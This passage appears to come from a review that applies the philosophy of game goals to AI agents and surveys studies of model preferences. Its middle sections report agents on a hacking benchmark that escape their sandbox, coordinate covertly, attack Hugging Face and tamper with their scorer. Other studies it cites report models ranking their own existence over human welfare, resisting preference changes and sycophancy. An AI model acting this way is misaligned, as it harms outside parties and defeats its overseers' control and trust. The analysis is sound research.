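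A final clue is what the player chooses once the activity is over. Nguyen discusses an example from Millgram in which a car salesman takes a pill that makes him want moon-roofs, because his enthusiasm will help him sell them. Then he loses his job, and as a parting gift he can buy a car with a discount on all the extras. Millgram thinks the salesman will decline the moon-roof because he will remember why he acquired the desire, even though anyone who had watched him at work would have seen real enthusiasm.

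Millgram concludes that the salesman never had a genuine desire. Nguyen agrees about this case but thinks a player's wish to win is different. The salesman benefits from having the desire whether or not he ever buys a moon-roof. A player gets the struggle only by acting on the wish to win, so her reason for adopting the wish is also a reason to act on it. The wish can therefore be genuine and still disappear when the game ends.

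### Do game goals stay in the game?

Camp doubts that the end of play is the clean break assumed so far, after which people act on their lasting values. In her experience, even skilled and engaged players pay attention to one another's feelings, and their relationships outside the game affect their moves. She also suspects that players who become completely absorbed have sometimes slipped into achievement play, because winning is so attractive. They may not notice this, in which case asking them why they play wouldn't help much.

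Camp also worries that playing a game can form habits. Someone who plays Monopoly just to placate a whining child might end up quicker to notice chances to exploit other people's financial weaknesses. Camp herself dislikes the game, even though she is confident that she can put its ruthlessness aside afterwards. Her play reveals that she can be ruthless and even revel in it, and she takes that to be a fact about her real character.

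Nguyen replies that he claimed only that some striving play can be sealed off from life, not that all of it is. Total absorption suits chess tournaments and the Olympics better than family gatherings, where a player may look up from the game now and then to check whether everyone is having a good time.

Nguyen's more interesting reply is that lasting concerns can cross the barrier into a game, and even end it, but the reasons a player has within the game don't apply outside it. He describes plotting to destroy a friend's economy in a board game while fetching her a pillow for her bad back. His concern for her would be a reason to stop if she became miserable, but his wish to beat her was no reason to withhold the pillow. A person who ruthlessly takes people's homes in business and is charitable at weekends has to explain the inconsistency, but a player who collects red tokens in one game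 and avoids them in another does not.

Nguyen also concedes that players bring some of themselves into the game. He likes chaos and improvisation and makes wild, over-ambitious moves, while his friend Andrew likes order and makes plans that nobody can interrupt. The rules of basketball determine whom a player should help, but not whether to play flashily or carefully. An observer may therefore learn more about a player's lasting traits from how she tries to win than from the fact that she tries. The observer learns nothing from ruthlessness in a game that requires it, but learns more from a taste for risk if cautious play would have worked as well.

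Nguyen's reply is convincing about reasons, but it doesn't fully answer Camp's point about habits. After a game of Monopoly, a player may have no reason to exploit anyone and still be quicker to see how she could. Nguyen's claim that game reasons stay inside the game is also partly true by definition. When the poker players still want to win away from the table, he classifies them as achievement players, so they don't count against his claim about striving players. This usage is consistent, but we still have to find out how many people are striving players and how long they remain so.

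### What games leave out

Millgram accepts most of Nguyen's account but doubts that games are a representative sample of how people act. People keep the games they enjoy, so games tend to leave out the kinds of decision that would make them worse to play. Chess players don't propose halfway through a match that weakening the king's armies should be enough, or ask whether a pawn can move like a knight just this once. Outside games, people have to work out what matters to them and often renegotiate the rules.

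They also have to deal with considerations they couldn't have foreseen. Millgram wrote his paper during a trip, while quarantined under Israel's coronavirus measures. He had good reasons for travelling and hadn't expected public health policy to bear on his decision. A chess player may also miss something, but knows in advance that it can matter only by affecting the chance of checkmate.

If Millgram is right, we can learn from games how someone pursues a goal set by the rules, but not much about how they choose goals or give them up. Nguyen replies that the goal is fixed only once a player has picked a game. People try a game, ask whether it was worthwhile, and choose another, much as they try out careers and hobbies. The board game *Tigris & Euphrates* scores each player on whichever kind of goods they have least of, so people spend the game worrying about their weaknesses. Someone who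 has also played games that reward the largest total can compare what each goal was like to pursue.

Millgram grants that this helps, but notes that most library users fetch the book they need without exploring the shelves, and he expects most players to treat games similarly. Nguyen's reply implies that the evidence about a player's values is in their choice between games, which again they make outside any single game.

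Millgram also raises the possibility that children and people training for a profession take on their goals as players do, and then forget having done so. Children can't have acquired their most basic goals through argument, because they would already have needed some concerns for the arguments to appeal to. People training for a profession are in a similar position, since outsiders often can't understand its standards. If so, a lasting goal would be like a game goal held for a very long time.

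Millgram suggests exploring this idea but doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. Even if it is, how someone acquired a goal doesn't determine how widely she now pursues it. A lawyer may have learned to care about winning arguments in the same way that she learned to care about green tokens, but that wouldn't tell an observer whether she also tries to win arguments at home.

### Value capture

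The boundary is weakest where a scoring system covers a large part of someone's life. Twitter scores its users through likes, retweets and follows. Nguyen argues that these goals are fixed in advance like those of a game, and that users who internalise them undermine their own autonomy. In *Games*, he discusses value capture, in which a simplified goal replaces a richer one. For example, someone might join Twitter to exchange ideas and gradually come to care about how many likes her posts get.

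Simple goals are part of a game's appeal because they give players a rest from the many vague and conflicting values of ordinary life. Players can also stop and ask whether the game was worth playing, which is harder when the scoring system is part of their work or education. Nguyen mentions that he once valued being a successful philosopher by the standards of a particular ranking system, and that gaining status meant reading many papers full of technical hairsplitting. This sounds like a mild case of value capture, although he eventually moved on to other goals. Camp worries that games can encourage value capture even when nobody applies a particular score outside the game, because players may come to expect goals in general to be clear.

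Value capture also makes choices outside the activity harder to interpret. If the Twitter user starts planning her holidays around what will attract likes, she evidently values likes even when she is off the site. But she may not have valued them when she joined. To find out whether she brought this goal to Twitter or acquired it there, an observer would have to compare her choices before and after she joined.

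People usually stop wanting a game's arbitrary targets, such as green tokens, when the game ends. The wish to win is less reliably confined to the game, since some people bring it to every game and others may slip into it. Habits of attention are the least reliably confined, because they could persist in a player who no longer cares about the result. The separation between game and life probably holds better for a short game that people choose freely than for a ranking they work under for years. How often it fails is an open question, because Camp and Nguyen argue largely from examples and their own experience of play, and neither estimates how many players slip into achievement play or how long habits formed by playing Monopoly last.

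## Does an AI agent pursue a task's goal as a player pursues a game's?

The rules of a board game specify what the players should collect and how they may collect it. A prompt can similarly give a language-model agent a goal it was not pursuing before, such as finishing with the most coins, and limit how the agent may reach it. Given a different prompt, the model pursues something else. This looks a lot like the behaviour of Nguyen's friends, who cared about green tokens for an evening and then swept them into a bag.

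Models can easily take up new preferences. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchanged one for one. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people prefer one currency, for example that people chose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chance. They took the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency that people supposedly preferred, although less so when this meant giving up half the lottery's value. The preferred currency was Tenits in half of the 400 sessions and Tanas in the other half, so the models can't have already had the preference.

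Short phrases also affect which tasks models choose. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) offered five older models pairs of tasks and added a sentence to one task in each pair. The models strongly avoided that task when the sentence described effort on it as futile. They chose it more often when the sentence promised $1,000, even though they had no way to spend the money.

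One problem with comparing the models' preference for Tenits to play is that a player accepts a goal, usually for a reason, whereas nobody asked the models to want Tenits. In another study, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models only that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This is no evidence that people prefer Tenits, because anyone might take the larger number. The models still favoured Tenits. They seem to have picked up the preference from the surrounding text, without anything like Suits's lusory attitude.

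Second, each of Yechiam and Tarabeih's sessions started with no record of the others. Nguyen's friends remember the green tokens but no longer care about them, whereas a model with no record of Tenits has no earlier goal to put aside. A better test of whether models can put a goal aside would be to give an agent new instructions while the old ones are still in its context.

### Whose purpose does the task serve?

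A striving player has lasting ends that the game serves, such as exercise or friendship. It is unclear whether a language model has anything comparable. It may have none and just do what each prompt specifies. It may have only the ends of its persona, which would change if the persona did. Or training may have given it ends that stay the same across prompts, such as getting a high score on whatever task it is given. The last two possibilities overlap, because training also produces the model's default persona.

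The role-play account of language models supports the second possibility. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) sets out this account, although others had described models as simulators a year earlier. On this account, a model produces text by simulating a character. A chatbot normally answers by predicting what a helpful AI assistant would say, but after a prompt about a ruthless merchant, it predicts what the merchant would say. If the account is right, concluding from the coin game that the model wants coins is like concluding from a performance of *Macbeth* that the actor wants to be king.

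We could find out what an actor wants by observing him offstage. If a model is always presenting some character, including when it answers as an assistant, it may have no behaviour out of character for us to observe.

### Do preferences change with the persona?

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's preferences depend on its persona. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests, and had it choose one to complete. They estimated each task's utility from these choices. They did this first without a persona prompt, so that the model used its default persona, the Assistant, and then with prompts describing other personas, including a mathematician with no patience for creative writing and an openly evil character.

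The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, the only negative correlation among the fifteen prompted personas. The figure is close to zero, so across the whole pool the evil persona's preferences were mostly unrelated to the Assistant's rather than opposite to them. Adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" hardly changed the default preferences, with a correlation of 0.975.

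Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the Assistant's utilities from the model's internal activity, then applied it to the other personas. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, it should have failed on the evil persona, but its predictions had a weak positive correlation (0.243) with that persona's actual utilities. For every persona tested, the probe's predictions matched the persona's utilities better than the Assistant's own utilities did.

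They also raised the model's activity along the direction the probe had found for one task in a pair and lowered it for the other. This moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% on average across six personas. Gemma's personas therefore seem to share part of a mechanism for marking tasks as preferred, though they prefer different tasks. A player may similarly have one capacity for wanting things, which she directs at green tokens in one game and at checkmate in another.

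The mechanism could instead represent what the prompt calls for. Gilg and colleagues argue against this, partly because they could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks despite its prompt. They accept that other explanations involving instructions remain possible.

Some people think of personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent had preferences of its own, probes trained on several personas might have converged on them. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. That counts somewhat against an underlying agent, but their probes can detect only fairly simple patterns, and results from one model may not apply to others. Altering activity in the same way in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B did not control choices as it had in Gemma. A probe also barely transferred between Qwen's default Assistant and a version trained to be sadistic. Larger models may keep their personas'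 preferences more separate.

The Assistant's preferences are the best candidate here for something that outlasts a task, because they return whenever no prompt replaces them. They change when the prompt does, but nothing in these experiments suggests that the Assistant becomes evil to serve its own ends, the way a striving player adopts the wish to win to serve hers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

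In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could break into software. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Agents were told they would fail if they used any other approach. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken through the specified flaw, which they didn't intend.

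Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

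In Suits's terms, these agents were cheats, since they pursued the goal without keeping to the rules. But their goal was a passing grade rather than a working solution. Many looked for a way to pass even though they were already confident that their task was impossible. A player who cared about the puzzle would probably have lost interest once they thought it was impossible.

The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. METR concluded that they carried out the attack mainly to understand how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held material from other test runs that would help.

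### What supports METR's account of the motive?

The order of events is good evidence for it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. The attack began about two days later, by which time they had little need to steal flags. In between, they organised several large projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these. One of the main coordinators also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after finding no link to the test's own systems, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

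METR also used AI agents to analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They tagged each one with every motive it appeared to express:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
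| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These add up to 367 tags, or between three and four motives per agent, so the 97 is less decisive than it looks. When only one main motive could be named per agent, it was recorded as understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and as finding solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR thinks the two were often hard to separate, since an agent might want to see other attempts to learn how they were scored.

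METR's researchers didn't have time to check the tags carefully. They had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. The busiest hour may also be unrepresentative, because agents joining then could have done so because others had. METR reports that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting.

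The agents' interest in their own grades doesn't explain everything they did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn about the scorer. In several cases, they thought they had little to lose because they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. But a wish to pass can't explain why an agent with nothing left to gain would help others pass. Another agent cancelled its experiment after deciding that the risk to its task was too high, so its own grade evidently still mattered to it.

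Training might explain it. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Role-play might also explain it. The agents wrote about the "collective", altruism and sacrifice, as a model might when continuing a story about a band of agents in trouble. The tags can't rule this out, because they classify the reasons in the text without showing whether those reasons belong to a character.

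METR's account is therefore fairly well supported as a description of what the agents were trying to find out, but there is much less evidence about why they cared.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never ran the check they feared, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An agent with the same goal and a correct belief would have cheated quietly and had little reason to attack anyone. Like Alice's call in the poker game, the attack depended on a belief as well as a goal, though here the agents had written the belief down.

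### How a task-bound goal can do harm outside the task

Even if METR is right about the motive, and each agent would have lost all interest in the scorer when its run ended, the agents still entered another company's systems and shared some of its private records on their message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached the systems of other outside organisations.

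The harm was possible because an agent pursuing a goal limited to one task can still affect anything within its reach. This hardly matters in a board game, where moving a token affects only other tokens. Nguyen could plot against his friend's economy in the game and still fetch her a pillow, because nothing he did on the board could physically hurt her. OpenAI's sandbox was meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting anything outside it, but the agents got out.

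People usually have another safeguard, the circuit breakers Ferrero describes, which make them abandon a game in an emergency. A few of the agents behaved somewhat like this. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using its illegitimate access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering.

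Such cases were rare. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. When METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, it found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. If the agents had lasting ends that could have stopped the attack, those ends were mostly too weak to do so.

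The agents may also have had less welcome lasting tendencies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure) as a common problem in training and evaluations. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), other agents cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI adds that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they put in more reasoning effort.

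The goal of capturing a particular flag is limited to one task. Refusing to give up and pursuing whatever score is on offer could be traits that an agent brings to every task, much as Nguyen brings his taste for chaos to every board game. The incident makes this plausible, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the questions that would test it, including whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

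### What if the agent knows it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness means a model recognises a test, or acts as if it did. People usually worry a model will behave better when it knows someone is watching, which would make tests too reassuring. In the ExploitGym runs, awareness of the scorer seems to have made the agents behave worse. They had read the benchmark's paper, formed a theory about how it was scored, and spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

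METR's classifier detected clear interest in tampering with the record in at least 20% of the agents, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had successfully falsified, all of them small experiments. These figures don't measure evaluation awareness, because an agent can recognise a test and still follow the rules. This test was easy to recognise because the instructions mentioned failing the task.

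An agent that is aware of a test may also hold several beliefs about it, such as that it will be scored, that a person will look at what it did, or that nothing it does has real consequences. These agents thought a great deal about the automated scorer and rarely about hiding from people. They even left their written reasoning unaltered, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it.

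The agents' beliefs about consequences matter most for judging their motives. An agent that thought Hugging Face was just part of the test would have been acting more like a chess player capturing a pawn. METR's evidence suggests the agents didn't think this, although it comes from samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. The agents often described what they were doing as unintended, and METR saw none that concluded the attack was part of the test. In another transcript, an agent that had come across exposed secrets called them evidence of a "real" security breach.

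All this makes both good and bad behaviour in tests harder to interpret. A model that behaves well may be doing what it thinks will earn a high score, and one that behaves badly may be reacting to a scorer it has imagined. In ordinary use there may be no scorer, and the particular reason for this attack would disappear. But if training has taught a model to act as though it is always being scored, it might behave in much the same way. To generalise from the test, a researcher would need to know what the agent believes about scoring in the new setting, as well as how it behaved in the test.

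### Does the motive matter if the harm is real?

A year before the attack, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had criticised how their field infers motives. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compares research on AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their subjects, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing, and they recommend that scheming research avoid the same mistakes. Staged tests make these mistakes especially tempting, because the experimenter designs the situation and can pick out the most striking transcripts.

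Other people care mainly about what the agents did. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI calling the incident a "warning shot" because the agents took dangerous actions that no human had directed. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also calls it a major warning shot. Neither judgement requires the agents to have wanted to harm anyone. Hugging Face's records were exposed whether the agents wanted power, wanted a test score, or were continuing a story about hackers.

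This is a good reason to take the attack seriously without first settling what the agents wanted. But anyone trying to prevent another attack still has to ask what they wanted. If the agents were trying to understand the scorer, then removing the impossible tasks, or telling the agents exactly how they would be scored, might have prevented the attack. If they wanted access to other people's systems for its own sake, they would probably have sought it on another occasion.

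The incident answers part of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism. Although the test was artificial, the agents attacked Hugging Face's real servers, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in. The criticism applies much better to descriptions of what the agents felt and wanted. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board, which makes it very easy to imagine an excited person. METR warns that it relied on anecdotes selected and summarised by an AI system, often without being able to verify them. If all those quotations were misleading, the attack would be just as serious, but METR's account of the motive would lose much of its support.

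## What do language models choose when they must choose between tasks or outcomes?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing a job that OpenAI had given them, so the attack reveals little about what they would have chosen to work on. Researchers have tried three ways of letting models choose. Some ask which of two hypothetical outcomes the model prefers. Others offer two tasks and have the model do the one it picks. A third approach is to set no task and record what the model does.

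A model can be asked to choose between descriptions of any outcomes, including deaths, elections and its own shutdown. Its answer has no effect on those outcomes, so it is only a stated preference. A choice between tasks is a revealed preference because the model gets the task it picks, but the options are limited to things it can do in the experiment. When nobody sets a task, the model also decides what the options are, so an observer can see what it did but not what it turned down.

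### Choosing between described outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events for *Utility Engineering* (2025), such as receiving a coffee mug or physicists discovering a new particle. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to select about 9,000.

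They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model and tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. GPT-4o's utilities predicted which outcome it would prefer 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to coin flips. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning (a correlation of 0.76), and preference cycles fell below 1% for the largest models. Larger models were also more consistent about gambles. The utility they assigned to an even chance of $100 or nothing was closer to the average of their utilities for the two outcomes.

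The results show that large models order these outcomes in a stable way, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have acquired value systems "in a meaningful sense". But a model could also produce a stable ordering by estimating how good most people would consider each event, and it would get better at this as it learned more about people. Larger models' utilities were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because the models learned from overlapping text. Overlapping text could explain the similarity whether the models have acquired values or are estimating people's opinions.

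Mazeika and colleagues treated people from different countries as different goods and worked out how many of one a model would exchange for another. In their illustration, one American life is worth five Norwegian ones. When asked directly, models denied ranking lives this way. Some also put their own existence above human well-being. Larger models were less willing to accept changes to their preferences, although they also disliked gaining coercive power. Most of the models had very similar preferences on 150 proposals for US policy, which Mazeika and colleagues link to earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

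These exchange rates can make a slight preference look extreme. Suppose a model only barely prefers saving 50 people to saving 10. A small preference for one nationality is then enough to offset the difference in numbers, which produces an exchange rate of five to one. The model may have a troubling bias, but its main failing could be that it hardly responds to how many people are saved.

### When a model may decline to choose

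In a forced choice, a model can't answer that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by ranking 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking the model to choose between two values in the abstract. The other came from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model had to choose between two actions that expressed different values. The paper calls the dilemma choices revealed preferences, although the dilemmas were hypothetical.

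In some versions, they also let models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". This had a large effect on how well the two rankings agreed.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models |
| May decline | Forced choice | Usually much higher; rises from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

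When models were allowed to decline, they did so on 48% to 100% of the abstract questions. Mahajan and colleagues built the rankings only from the remaining answers, which probably reflect the models' clearest priorities. That would explain why these rankings predicted forced choices in the dilemmas better. But some models also declined in nearly every dilemma, leaving too few answers to rank 16 values reliably. The low correlations in the last row are therefore weak evidence that models' values change between abstract questions and dilemmas.

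The relationship between a model's capability and how well its rankings matched also depended on the protocol. Among the 16 models with a capability score, the rankings of more capable models tended to match better when models could decline only the abstract questions (a rank correlation of 0.58). There was no significant relationship under the other two protocols. A researcher who tried only one protocol could easily have mistaken its result for a general fact about language models.

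"Depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. A forced answer can still be informative, because a model that picks the same option every time, whichever order the options come in, must have some disposition to favour it. But the same model might answer "Depends" if it could, so its consistency doesn't measure how strong that disposition is. This matters for predicting agents' behaviour, because an agent at work usually has options besides the two a researcher would offer it.

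### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. They ran three experiments.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Half the tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and half were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. For the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference grew with capability among the nine models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83). Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58, which was not statistically significant.

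Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. They point out that models weren't simply saving effort, because then they would have avoided long creative tasks just as much. But the tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, had right answers. Sorting 160 words gives a model more chances to make a mistake than sorting 80, and a model trained to be correct might choose the shorter list for that reason. Researchers could test this with a tedious task that has no wrong answers, such as writing out arbitrary numbers.

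In another experiment, models chose between 180 real questions of nine kinds from the website Quora and 20 invented "leisure" questions. To write the leisure questions, Wang and colleagues collected what models wrote when they could write about anything, then had a model invent questions that might have prompted it. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models. One leisure question asks what is so special about fungi, which resembles a request to explain a concept, so the preference for leisure questions may partly be a preference for explaining things.

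Wang and colleagues also used a larger set of 514 questions to estimate how features of a question affected its chance of being chosen. They report the effects in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The last column converts their figures into the chance of choosing a question with the feature over an otherwise similar question without it.

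| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| Answering carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues describe the avoidance of unwelcome truths as covert sycophancy. They argue that training has taught models not to flatter people openly, but that models still prefer not to tell people what they don't want to hear. The avoidance appeared in all 20 models. Each model had labelled the questions itself, so its reaction to a question might have affected both its label and its choice. However, the overall pattern was the same when Wang and colleagues used each question's most common label across all the models.

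The motive for avoiding these questions is less certain. A model might expect the asker to be upset, or it might find the questions harder to answer well. One test would be to add a note that the asker wants a blunt answer and won't mind bad news. If the models then stopped avoiding the questions, concern about the asker's reaction would be the better explanation.

The remaining experiment used 180 work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real occupations. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate and retail. Their preferences were less alike for work than for questions. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.53 for sectors of work and 0.79 for kinds of question.

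Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers want models to do tedious work, for instance, and have no obvious reason to make them dislike real estate. But training can have unintended effects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't compare these models with versions from before post-training, so it remains unclear where the preferences came from.

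### Position bias and preference cycles

More capable models had fewer preference cycles in the Quora experiment (a correlation of −0.67). This seems to confirm what Mazeika and colleagues found for described outcomes, although position bias can also produce cycles. If a model always picks the first option and the researcher randomises the order of each pair, its choices between tasks are as random as coin flips, and a quarter of all sets of three tasks will form a cycle.

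Some models' choices depended heavily on the order of the options. On work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever option came first by odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second option, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, favoured the second option when choosing between questions but the first when choosing between work tasks. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, in which they asked models to choose hotel rooms for a user. Several smaller models consistently picked the first room whatever it offered, and some of the fitted preferences implied that a higher price made a room more attractive. Reusens and colleagues excluded these models from their main analysis.

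Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models that had a strong position bias. For questions, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60 but remained significant, although the rank correlation did not. For work tasks, the correlation was −0.25 and no longer significant (p = 0.42). The apparent trend on work tasks may therefore come largely from weak models that chose by position, but only 13 models were left, so a substantial trend is still possible.

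Wang and colleagues consider the full set of models more representative, because cyclical choices are incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable for judging how consistently a model will behave, but the full set is less convincing as evidence that capable models have better-formed preferences. Those models may only be better at considering both options before they choose.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options, so position bias makes a model's preferences look weaker. A model that always picked "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes. If larger models are less biased by position, they will seem more decisive even if their preferences are no stronger.

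Reasoning might reduce position bias. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that could reason before answering had much smaller position biases than those that couldn't, about a quarter the size on work tasks. Buchanan and Foster found the opposite when they asked four models to explain their choice of portfolio before making it. The results may differ because training a model to reason has a different effect from asking it to explain its choice, or because the two studies used different models and tasks.

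### Does having to do the task make the choice consequential?

Wang and colleagues argue that the choices had real consequences for the models, which had to do what they chose. They compare this to experiments in which economists pay people according to their choices, so people lose out if they misreport what they want.

Requiring a model to do the task it chooses makes the choice part of its behaviour. A model that claims to like sorting words has to sort them. But payment makes people's choices more reliable because we already know that people want money, and we don't know whether a model cares which task it does. If it doesn't, having to do the task gives it no more reason to choose carefully than a hypothetical question would. The design assumes that models have something at stake, so it can't be evidence that they do.

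A tedious task takes up time that people could spend on something else, but the models had no other use for their time. For the work tasks, Wang and colleagues also cut the models off after 300 tokens, which is only a few paragraphs. They point out that the models didn't know about the cut-off when they chose, so it couldn't have affected their choices, but the models still did very little of the work.

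A better test would give the same models the same pairs of tasks twice, asking them once to choose a task and do it, and once only to choose. If the choices differed, that would show that the prospect of doing the work matters. Wang and colleagues didn't include this comparison. Their results on tedious tasks show that models respond to how much work an option involves, but the models might have given the same answers to a hypothetical question.

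It would also help to let models refuse both tasks. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment whose options included "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". A model that usually chose a tedious task over doing nothing would hardly be averse to tedium, even if it chose shorter tedious tasks over longer ones.

### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

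Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and several cards report task preferences. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic offered models pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks. The best predictors of their choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than any other tested model's, and it was the first to significantly prefer tasks that gave it more freedom to explore.

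The results on helpfulness and harm match those of Wang and colleagues, and are what one would expect from training a model to be helpful and harmless. The preference for difficult tasks is more surprising. A model that chose tasks mainly to avoid mistakes would presumably pick easy ones, so this preference is some evidence against explaining tedium aversion as fear of error. But Wang and colleagues didn't test Mythos Preview, and the models they tested may have been more cautious.

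Two Anthropic system cards from 2026 report opposite changes in how models weigh helpfulness against their own welfare. Claude Sonnet 5 was more willing than earlier models to give up some helpfulness in exchange for changes meant to improve its own welfare, while Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat more willing than its predecessors to put helpfulness ahead of its own circumstances. Mythos 5 also preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. A result from one model may therefore not hold for the next, even when both come from the same developer.

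A model's preference for a task can depend on how the user presents it as well as on its content. Sonnet 5 showed no aversion to tasks that a user presented coldly or contemptuously. Anthropic lists this as a change from previous models, whose preferences apparently depended partly on how the user asked.

### Giving something up

A model that picks one task over another may have only a slight preference for it. To measure the strength of a preference, researchers can attach a penalty to the preferred option. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used this method. As Wang and colleagues describe the experiment, a model tried to earn points in an artificial game, but earning the maximum number brought a penalty, such as being shut down.

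This design can reveal more than a simple choice would if researchers vary how many points the model must give up. A model that disliked being shut down should give up more points to avoid it than to avoid a minor inconvenience, and a large enough reward should lead it to accept shutdown. If the number of points made no difference to a model's choices, it would be hard to describe the model as trading one thing for another.

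Even a clear trade-off would be hard to interpret. The points matter only because the prompt makes them the aim of the game, so an agent that gave up points to avoid shutdown might care little about points. It might also have learned from stories that AI systems resist shutdown. Wang and colleagues classify the experiment as a study of stated preferences, presumably because the model only reads about the consequences.

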